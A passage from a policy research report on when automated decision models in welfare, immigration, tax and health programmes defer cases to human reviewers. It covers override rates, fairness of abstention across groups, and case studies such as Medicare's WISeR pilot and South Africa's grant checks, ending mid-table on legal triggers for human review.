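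Teams that saw a score made better choices about which families to investigate, though they didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations toward high scores. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% otherwise. The meeting notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family slightly more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the effort of piecing together a long history, and left them more attention for the new allegation, which the model didn't use.

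Almost all of the benefit came from the harder cases, such as the half whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". A deferring model would pass these cases to people. In the Serengeti experiment, by contrast, seeing the model's output made people worse at hard cases. There, the model gave a doubtful answer to the same question people were answering, based on the same photograph. In Colorado, it summarized one part of the evidence, and the team could consider that summary alongside another part. A summary of what the model found is therefore likely to be more useful than its best guess to an official who receives a deferred claim.

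Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, the teams that had the scores did about as well or slightly better.

### Override rates in public systems

The share of recommendations that officials reject varies enormously between systems.

| System | Who can overrule it | Share overruled |
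|---|---|---|
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | job center clerks | just under 1% |
| VioGén, risk scores for domestic violence, Spain | police officers | about 5% |
| Pretrial risk scores, first US field trial | a judge | about 30% |
| Mandatory labels, Allegheny County | call workers | 34% |

It's tempting to read the top of this table as signing off and the bottom as real review, but the rate alone can't settle that. Let *e* be the share of a yes/no model's recommendations that are wrong. Officials override a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *a* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

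$$e(1-d) + (1-e)\,a$$

which is lower than *e* only if

$$\frac{d}{a} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, officials reduce the number of mistakes only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The table applies this to 1,000 invented recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| How officials override | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Errors after review |
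|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, at random | 10 | 1 | 9 | 108 |
| 5%, at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| 5%, mostly wrong ones | 50 | 41 | 9 | 68 |
| 30%, at random | 300 | 30 | 270 | 340 |

The two offices that override 5% look identical in a report to the minister, but one makes half as many errors as the other. Review is also easier to justify on hard cases. If the model would be wrong on 40% of them, as on the two middle rows of the thousand invented claims, officials help if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The Allegheny figures can't be used in this formula, because a correctly calculated score doesn't establish whether a particular call deserves an investigation.

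In the American trial, overrides were frequent, but error rates did not differ significantly with and without the recommendations, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. A separate study of 62 judges found that some beat the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using relevant facts that it didn't have. Others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would break the terms of release. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of officers who supervise offenders, found no improvement in prediction when officers replaced the tool's risk level with their own.

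Spain's low override rate is harder to interpret. VioGén scores a woman's risk of further abuse from her answers to a police questionnaire, and the score guides how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, although they could raise it. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. This is strong evidence that the scores miss some women in grave danger, but weaker evidence about the officers' decisions, because the figure doesn't show how many of the 55 had told police something that should have raised their score, or how many other women survived because an officer raised theirs.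 Spain announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks overrode just under 1% of the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a profile in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. This suggests that they usually approved the computer's choice without careful review.

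Official counts can also miss disagreement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research reporting that child welfare caseworkers sometimes change what they enter to get the score they think is right. The log then shows the caseworker agreeing with the model.

A model that defers makes no recommendation, so an office can't calculate how often reviewers override it. The office could instead add closed claims to the reviewers' ordinary work and compare their decisions with the verified outcomes. Attaching the deferral message to a random half of these claims would also show whether the message changes decisions. A reviewer who signs off without examining the files will give nearly all of them the same answer, even when a document clearly supports the opposite one.

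### When review helps

Information that the model lacks probably matters most. Call workers in Allegheny had the call itself and the correct records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. The Serengeti participants had no extra information and did no better than chance on the photographs that the model got wrong. But extra information isn't enough. The clinicians could read each patient's medical history and examination findings, which the model didn't use, and they still missed more illness when the model deferred.

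People need time to use the information. In Colorado the benefit was concentrated in the quarter of cases that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. This suggests that a clerk with two minutes per file would lose much of what review can offer. It doesn't prove that longer meetings cause better decisions, because those discussions were long due to the complexity of the cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

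Officials also need to be able to disagree with the model without being penalized. Formal barriers don't always stop them. Workers in Allegheny overrode a third of the mandatory labels, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. The Polish clerks had the formal power to override but were afraid to use it. In the humanities grants case, the court found that there had been no meaningful review.

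Software can also influence the choice. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend the next step in immigration cases. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, says officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and have longer to reverse a rejection. The information regulator, the ICO, quotes the Home Office's reply that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An official with a backlog still saves time by accepting. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that difference and might make officials more careful. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organizational responsibility, notes that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information.

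The evidence on feedback is the weakest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare experiments in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. People did fairly well in a study where they learned after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies where they didn't, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Public offices seldom give this kind of feedback, because an official who wrongly stops a payment may never hear of the appeal, and one who wrongly decides not to investigate a child's case may never hear any more about it.

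### From hospitals to benefits offices

Neither experiment that used an explicit deferral message involved officials. The clinicians worked through patient cases on a screen, in about 20 minutes, for a $50 gift card. They couldn't order another test, whereas a benefits official can phone an employer. The official also has a caseload, a manager and perhaps a savings target. These differences could make officials better or worse than the clinicians at handling a deferral.

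Training and setting change how often people follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The clinicians' 42% therefore isn't a reliable estimate for an office's own staff.

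The kind of task gives some reason to take the hospital results seriously. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where somebody could establish the facts, while studies of people ignoring algorithms mostly concern predictions. Checking a benefit claim is closer to diagnosis, such as reading a chest X-ray, than to predicting whether a defendant will come back to court.

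If a deferral makes officials less likely to act, as it seems to have done with the clinicians, who is harmed depends on what acting means. Officials checking for overpayments would correct fewer of them, at the state's expense. Officials deciding new applications, where acting means granting the benefit, would turn away more people who qualify.

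## Who gets sent to human review, and is that fair?

Models tend to send people with thin or unreliable records to human review more often, because the evidence about them is weaker. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income American mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. About half of it came from the credit files themselves, which, for example, held fewer loans or a shorter history, and a better algorithm can't supply that missing information.

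A benefits office may have the same problem with self-employed claimants, who have no employer to confirm their earnings. In the table, the employees' claims are the thousand invented claims from the start of the report, and the self-employed claims are a second invented set. In both sets, 210 claims are overpaid and the scores are calibrated. The model abstains on scores of 0.40 and 0.60.

| Score | Employees | Self-employed | Outcome |
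|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 720 | 620 | not overpaid |
| 0.40 | 120 | 275 | defer |
| 0.60 | 60 | 85 | defer |
| 0.90 | 100 | 20 | overpaid |
| Coverage | 82% | 64% | |

The same rule sends 180 employees and 360 self-employed people to human review. Error rates on the claims the model decides are nearly equal, at 5.6% and 5.2%, so an office that looked only at errors would miss the difference in how many people are sent to review.

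Thin records don't always lead to more deferrals. If the self-employed had empty files, they would all score the base rate of 0.21, and this rule would defer none of them. A review band starting at 0.15, as in the earlier benefit example with perfect reviewers, would defer them all.

### When abstaining widens the gap

Deferral lowers the error rate in both of these groups because a score means the same thing in each, which is often not true of real scores. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, and can even lower accuracy for the group where it was already lowest.

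One example is a model that detects fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and a confidence threshold won't flag these mistakes when the model is confident about them.

Whether abstaining raises accuracy for a group depends on how often the model was already right about that group. The model's least confident answers are right about half the time, so the first deferrals remove similar numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 employees' claims and 40 of 100 seasonal workers' claims, and it defers five right answers and five wrong ones from each group. Accuracy on the remaining claims rises to 94% for employees (85 of 90) but falls to 39% for seasonal workers (35 of 90). Average accuracy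 still rises from 65% to 67%.

Jones and colleagues proved a general version. An answer's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve or another symmetric curve that meets a mild condition on its shape. Raising the threshold then steadily improves accuracy for that group if the model was right more than half the time when it answered every case, and steadily lowers it if the model was right less than half the time.

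Even when accuracy improves in every group, the worst-served group can gain less than the others. As a benchmark, Jones and colleagues took the same numbers of right and wrong answers and spread them at random, without regard to group. If the model is right more than half the time in both groups, it can match this benchmark for the worse-served group at every threshold only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{worse}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \ge \frac{1-A_{\text{worse}}}{1-A_{\text{others}}}$$

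Here *A* is a group's accuracy without abstention, and *f*(0) measures how quickly the group's cases are deferred as the threshold starts to rise. If the model is wrong on 30% of self-employed claims and 10% of employees' claims, it must at first defer self-employed claims at at least three times the rate of employees' claims. An office that required equal deferral rates would fail this test, so a higher deferral rate for one group isn't unfair in itself.

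The experiments used five datasets in which models were known to pick up misleading cues.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst-served group as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair color in photographs | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | background | rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | chest tube or other device | rises and falls |
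| CivilComments | toxic online comments | mention of Christianity | rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences are logically related | negation words | rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. Jones and colleagues chose their datasets because they contain such cues, and none comes from a government, so the results can't show how common the problem is in public decisions. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a broader benchmark, also found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

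### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to calibrate the scores within each group. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that accuracy then rises in every group as the model abstains more. They also designed a training method that pushes a model toward this calibration, and tested it on census data from which they had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Averaged over all rates of abstention, the gap between the sexes in how often a yes was right fell from 22 percentage points to 2, while accuracy fell from 93% to 89%. On three other datasets, the gap shrank and accuracy rose, so the method doesn't always reduce accuracy. Training requires data on each person's group.

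A yes can be more reliable for one group than for another even if the scores are calibrated within each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* notes that a single threshold generally causes this difference, even when the scores are perfect. If the model had to decide every claim in the invented example, 21% of its flags on employees would be wrong (34 of 160), compared with 34% of its flags on the self-employed (36 of 105). Deferring the claims in the two middle rows lowers both figures to 10%.

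Jones and colleagues recommend group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. In their tests it made accuracy much more even across groups, and abstention then helped the worst-served groups too. But Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that on online comments, the error rate after group DRO rose as the model deferred more. With ordinary training, deferring 30% of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap between comments that mention white people and those that mention no identity group narrowed much less, from 19.9 points to 11.4. Only 276 test comments mentioned white people, so these gaps are rough, but the conflicting results on group DRO show that an office needs to test it together with its abstention rule.

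An office can also set a different rule for each group. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, using records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Their model labeled people as likely reoffenders or left them undecided. With one threshold for everyone, the label was wrong less often than the target rate for Black defendants and more often for all other defendants. Adjusting the rule for each group brought both groups' error rates to the target, with almost no increase in undecided cases.

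In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) present a method that lets an office set the share of each group's cases sent to human review. The office could use it to give a disadvantaged group more review, but they warn that this assumes reviewers are accurate and fair. The method also equalizes the share of yes answers across groups, which would be a mistake in fraud checks if overpayments are more common in one group.

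To use either method, an office must know each person's group when it makes the decision. That is easy for self-employment, but the office may not hold data on race or sex. A British office that used race or sex to set thresholds might also be discriminating directly, which the law almost never allows.

Very small groups may have too few past cases to calibrate anything. For such cases, the method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) chooses an answer consistent with the broader groups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This spares small groups some needless deferrals, but a self-employed musician may get an answer that fits the self-employed in general rather than self-employed musicians.

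### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues ask whether uneven deferral is lawful in Britain. They consider systems in which a model assists but a person makes every decision. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, some people get a decision informed by the model and others get one from an unaided official.

Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can do this by sending some groups to a slower, less consistent process more often. The office would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrongful refusals. It would need evidence that unaided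 officials make fewer mistakes on these cases and that no less discriminatory measure would work. Its defense is weaker if it could have removed the disparity by recalibrating the model.

A less discriminatory measure is to show the official the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally safer because everyone goes through the same process and the official loses no information.

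The researchers illustrate the choice between withholding and flagging uncertain predictions with a hypothetical model that labels offenders as low or high risk. They assume that a judge gives low-risk offenders a light sentence and high-risk offenders a strict one. Women and people from ethnic minorities are likely to get more uncertain predictions because the training data underrepresent them. If the system withholds these predictions, the judge decides alone and can't predict the future any better than the model. If it shows them with a yellow flag, the judge may follow a doubtful "high risk" anyway. The researchers worry most that the judge will override a doubtful "low risk" with a strict sentence. If judges do this more often to some groups, the flag harms people it was meant to protect.

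In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score at sentencing if it came with written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues expect such warnings to do little to improve decisions, because judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and tend to stay close to a number once they have seen it. They call for studies of whether warnings change override rates differently for different groups.

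In the photograph experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people who were told that the model had deferred to them were a little more accurate when they didn't also see its uncertain prediction. This is slight evidence for withholding the prediction. But the task was to spot animals, so the experiment gives no evidence about fairness between groups.

The legal argument for warnings is also weaker where a model decides the clear cases without an official. Officials then see only the doubtful cases, so there are two tracks whether or not they see the model's prediction.

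British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they start using a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a body is unlikely to meet the duty if it buys a model without asking the supplier about calibration within groups.

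### People for whom the model has no answer

Some people have so little data that a model returns no prediction for them. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, calls this algorithmic exclusion and gives the example of a credit model that needs five years of formal income history. A worker with informal jobs never gets a score, so an audit that compares approval rates among scored applicants will miss that worker. Tucker reports that many commercial systems return no prediction when data are missing instead of estimating the missing values.

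In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, written for the US consumer finance regulator, Kambara (2025) estimates that about one adult in eight had no credit score in December 2020. This includes 7.0 million adults (2.7%) who had no credit record and another 9.8% who had a record but no score. The corrected figures don't yet include a breakdown by race or income.

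Tucker wants laws on algorithmic bias to name exclusion as a separate harm. This would mean adding exclusion to two US Senate bills and the EU's AI Act, and requiring audits to identify people who lack the data a model needs. Credit agencies could also tell applicants which missing records might have changed the result.

The proposal doesn't cover what should happen to these people once an audit has found them. Tucker also acknowledges that counting missing outputs could encourage organizations to produce poor ones, but suggests that a poor output still gives auditors something to examine. In a benefits office, this incentive could bring back the forced decision, because filling empty files with averages would hide the exclusion from the audit. A safer audit would also record how the office decided cases where the model produced no output.

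### Is deferral a burden or a benefit?

Whether review is fair depends first on what the model would otherwise have done. Suppose the office stops payments to everyone the model flags. Among the self-employed claimants whose claims are deferred to human review, 199 are receiving the correct amount. If the model had to decide, it would leave 165 of them alone and wrongly cut off the other 34. Review gives those 34 a chance to keep their payments, but it can only make the 165 worse off.

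The table shows how the quality of review changes the result for claimants who are receiving the correct amount, assuming that reviewers are equally accurate for both groups.

| Correctly paid claimants, per 1,000 claims | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 96 | 199 |
| Cut off if the model decides every claim | 34 | 36 |
| Cut off with deferral, reviewers wrong on 5% | 15 | 12 |
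| Cut off with deferral, reviewers wrong on 20% | 29 | 42 |

When reviewers are accurate, deferral helps both groups, and the self-employed slightly more. When reviewers are inaccurate, it still helps employees but harms the self-employed, because far more of the self-employed go through review. Deferral stops helping employees when reviewers get 25% of cases wrong, and stops helping the self-employed at 17%. Reviewers may also make more mistakes on the self-employed if they see only the same limited files as the model.

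Waiting adds to the burden if payments stop. At £50 a week, a ten-week wait would withhold £48,000 in total from the correctly paid employees and £99,500 from the self-employed. If payments continue, as they now do for the first month of Britain's child benefit checks, neither group loses income during that time, although claimants still have to find documents and worry about the result.

Some people are best off when the system has no data on them. Tucker limits the proposal to predictions that benefit the people concerned, and gives immigration enforcement as a case where a prediction can hurt them. A fraud prediction can also hurt people, so having no score can be better for them, as long as the office doesn't treat a missing score as suspicious.

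Neither side of this argument has much measurement behind it. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work, and Sargeant and colleagues name longer waits and inconsistent officials as burdens without measuring them. An office that records how long deferred claimants wait could break those times down by group, along with its deferral rates and the share of reviewers' decisions reversed on appeal.

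## Which government procedures and laws send cases to a person?

The EU's travel authorization scheme and Norway's immigration directorate let software approve routine cases but leave every refusal to an official. US disability claims and Canadian visitor visas follow a similar pattern. German tax offices use a different method to choose which cases an official sees, one closer to deferring when in doubt.

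### Software that can't refuse

The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to find disability claims that staff can settle quickly. Its regulation on quick disability determinations requires that a claim have a high probability of success and that the agency expect to verify the claimant's statements easily and quickly. An examiner decides these claims ahead of the others. Claims that the examiner can't approve in full go through the ordinary procedure, as do those the model didn't pick.

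The second condition deals with missing evidence separately from the score. A gravely ill claimant whose hospital is slow to send records may be very likely to qualify, but the fast track cannot help until the records arrive. If the model makes a mistake about a claimant, they usually wait as long as they would have without it.

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. According to the department's published impact assessment, the software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer decides eligibility in all other cases, and checks every applicant on security and criminal grounds before issuing a visa.

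German tax offices may assess an income tax return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Under the Fiscal Code, the country's general tax law, the tax office's risk rules may flag the return, or an official may select it. The taxpayer can also write in a free-text field that something needs a person's attention, and the software must then pass the return to an official. The law also requires the offices to select a sufficient number of returns at random.

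Unlike the other two systems, the German one can produce an unwelcome result without an official's involvement, since most assessments are tax bills. As a safeguard, the taxpayer can trigger a review before the decision. This helps when relevant facts are missing from the file, such as when a payment that looks like income was a loan. It helps less if the taxpayer doesn't know that the facts are unusual. The random checks cover some of those cases and also give the offices verified outcomes for returns that looked unremarkable.

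### Approving automatically and abstaining when unsure

Automating only approvals is an extreme form of Chow's rule. In the earlier benefit example, the office stopped a payment without review only if the probability of ineligibility was above 0.985. That cut-off approaches 1 as the harm of a wrongful stop grows, so an office that never refuses automatically acts as if a wrongful refusal were infinitely harmful. In practice, the two rules often lead to the same decisions. None of the thousand invented claims scored above 0.90, so neither rule would have stopped a payment without review.

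A model that abstains only when it is unsure sends fewer cases to officials than a model that can only approve, and the gap is large when many applications are hopeless. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week, of which 600 are clearly eligible, 250 are doubtful and 150 are clearly ineligible. The first model sends officials the 250 doubtful applications, while the second sends 400 because it can't reject the 150 clearly ineligible ones. If officials can handle 300 a week, the office keeps up with the first model but falls behind by 100 a week with the second. After ten weeks, 1,000 applicants are waiting, and people with a good but complicated case are in the same queue as people who have no case.

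An office whose software can approve applications but not refuse them is safer if the model is confidently wrong. An unfamiliar case can get an extreme score in favor of refusal, and a model that abstains only on middling scores would refuse that applicant automatically. In the approval-only office, the same applicant reaches an official.

Blank fields are still a risk in an approval-only system. If the software codes a missing income as zero, it may approve people who earn too much. The state pays for the mistake, and the applicant may later have to repay the money. An office can avoid this by allowing automatic approval only when every required field is filled in. The Social Security Administration's condition on easy verification is a looser version of this rule.

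Officials may also draw conclusions from the fact that a case was sent to them. In the example, 150 of the 400 cases they receive are clearly ineligible, compared with 150 of all 1,000 applicants. An official who learns to expect refusals may read the doubtful files less generously. The hospital experiment on deferral messages found a broadly similar effect, and the approval-only design does nothing to prevent it.

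### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began requiring approval in six states for 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies use artificial intelligence tools to run the checks in this pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

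A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the company can approve a request, approve part of it, decline it or dismiss it. Before considering the medical question, the company checks basics such as whether the request has a valid patient name and concerns a service on the list. The guide gives "corrective actions" for the common reasons for dismissal, so a dismissal seems to be a request to fix the paperwork rather than a finding that the medical evidence is too weak to decide either way.

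CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every request that the company proposes to decline, so software alone can't decline one. Doctors can resubmit a declined request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology automates only approvals. On paper, WISeR therefore has the same protection against automatic refusals as the Canadian visa system.

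The payment rules, by contrast, give a company a share of the savings when it declines a request or claim that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, and nothing when it approves one. Suppose a refusal earns the company $100 if it stands, but earns nothing and costs $30 in extra work if it is overturned. Leaving audits aside, refusing then pays better than approving whenever the refusal has more than a 23% chance of standing. That chance depends on whether the doctor contests the refusal as well as on whether it is right, so the company earns as much from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one.

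To counter this, CMS audits the companies' decisions, cuts their payments for inaccurate or late ones, and takes back payments for refusals that doctors or patients successfully appeal. It also pays a company only once per patient for a given service, however many times the company refuses it, and the company bears the cost of processing resubmissions. These rules reduce the reward for careless refusals, but how much depends on how many uncontested refusals the auditors examine, which the payment document doesn't specify.

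HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of spinal steroid injections in the six pilot states fell by 15.0% relative to other states from January to June, and use of the pilot's other services fell by 19.5%. The figures come from a comparison by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the pilot probably caused the fall. Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Use would fall in the same way whether the pilot stopped useless injections, refused useful ones, or led patients to give up.

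Some patients and doctors had trouble with the process. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, because his clinic told him on the first trip that he now needed approval. In Texas, officials estimated that companies approved 62% of requests at the first attempt. An executive at an Ohio urology practice said the typical wait there was two weeks, against a target of 72 hours. The approval rate and the two-week wait come from *HEALTH CARE un-covered*, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, which took them from a *Washington Post* investigation.

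CMS's own letters support the complaints about delay. CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group which sued for records of the pilot, says they show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or correction plans within the first three months.

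Abe Sutton, who directs the part of CMS responsible for the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". CMS's head, Mehmet Oz, said its purpose is not to deny care. Some members of Congress want to end the pilot, and in June a House committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on it (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026), though a committee vote doesn't change the law.

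The early problems may fade as the companies finish their software, but they show that the requirement for a human decision does not cover delays. A correct approval that takes two months is a poor result for a patient in pain, even if no machine has refused the request.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model earlier in the process, to select which Universal Credit claims staff will review. The department confirmed in 2026 that the trial was part of its efforts to tackle fraud and incorrect payments. It set up a team in 2022 to look for errors in existing claims, and the government has extended the work to 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

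The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told IBTimes UK that staff decide what happens to every Universal Credit claim that its model selects for review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The model can't stop a payment or close a claim, but officials don't have to look at claims that it doesn't select.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of the reviews find a payment error, and worries about the stress on claimants whose reviews find none. About 21% of all Universal Credit claimants are overpaid, so choosing claims at random would do about as well if reviewers caught every overpayment. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may count errors differently and an ordinary review may miss errors that the official statisticians find.

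A better model could therefore help claimants as well as the state. If 21% of reviews find an error, staff must review 1,000 claims to find 210 errors, and the other 790 claimants are paid correctly. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, staff would find the same 210 errors in 500 reviews, and only 290 correctly paid claimants would be reviewed. The benefit to claimants shrinks, and can disappear, if the department uses the time saved to carry out more reviews.

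The researchers also say that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department replied that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion and that it supports vulnerable claimants through the process. It keeps some of the model's criteria secret to protect against fraud. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards apply to the trial and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performs badly. These reports do not include results from the trial.

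There is also little evidence about how claimants experience the reviews. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of them and is based on interviews with 22 claimants. So few interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common they are.

An older DWP model checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. As an unusual safeguard, the employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and doesn't know that a model made the referral, according to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. This should limit automation bias, because there is no score to follow, but the employee also doesn't learn from the model which fact was missing or odd. A neutral list of the facts to check would help without showing a score.

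### South Africa's automated grant checks

In South Africa, automated checks could refuse people the Social Relief of Distress grant, and a court found the checks unconstitutional. The grant, introduced in 2020, pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checked each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. From 2022 it also asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. The agency refused applicants who had received more than R624, the limit since August 2022.

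Both checks treated a record, either a database entry or a bank deposit, as proof of income. But people stayed on the unemployment insurance database after they had stopped working. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that 2.1 million of the 3.3 million rejections in the grant's first months came from that database, and that the agency later said up to 85% of those may have been wrong. The bank check counted every deposit, so if a neighbor sent a woman R700 to buy food for both households, the software treated all of it as her income.

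The two checks could also contradict each other. That would have been a natural reason to send the case to a person, but the bank check prevailed instead. A rejected applicant could appeal, but couldn't submit any evidence that was missing from the original application. Without new information, the people on the appeal tribunal had little chance of discovering that the R700 was for groceries.

In January 2025, Twala (2025) held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the database checks and the "fully automated" bank check were unreasonable and unconstitutional. He accepted that a large grant program needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the state was using these checks to keep eligible people out and save money. He also ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, that applicants must be able to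 apply in person, and that appeals must allow new evidence.

The Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of a person's means and argued that a wider appeal could correct mistakes. It also warned that excluding gifts and loans from income could raise the cost of the grant to as much as R60 billion a year. The Department of Social Development announced in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

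According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules arrived in 2022. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at 69%. Most of the fall in approvals came from people who didn't apply again, so these figures are weaker evidence against the checks than they look. The applicants in the case cited better evidence of wrongful refusals, a research estimate that outdated employment data led to the rejection of 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

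The ruling removes the two checks altogether and doesn't require an "undetermined" outcome. The applicants had asked Twala to strike down the rules for failing to say how officials should resolve a conflict between the checks. He criticized that gap and objected to giving officials unlimited discretion over the matter, but his final order doesn't address it. Gaffley, a legal scholar, stresses that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful, so a redesigned check might be lawful if it only prompted further questions.

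Britain's new bank checks are closer to that design. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told banks for the first time to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has been abroad too long. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag doesn't indicate fraud or wrongdoing and that its use in decisions on entitlement is limited.

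Twala (2025) gave the South African government leave to appeal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing on August 25, 2026, the applicants said the databases had a 33% wrongful exclusion rate and 99% of appeals were rejected. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the court reserved judgment, and the government was still waiting for it in late November.

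### What triggers human review in law

A law can require human involvement when a decision goes against someone, when the stakes are high, or when the system is unsure. None of the six current rules in the table depends on the model's uncertainty or requires an "unable to determine" outcome.

| Rule | Trigger | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | high stakes and no human involvement | usually, intervene if the person concerned asks |
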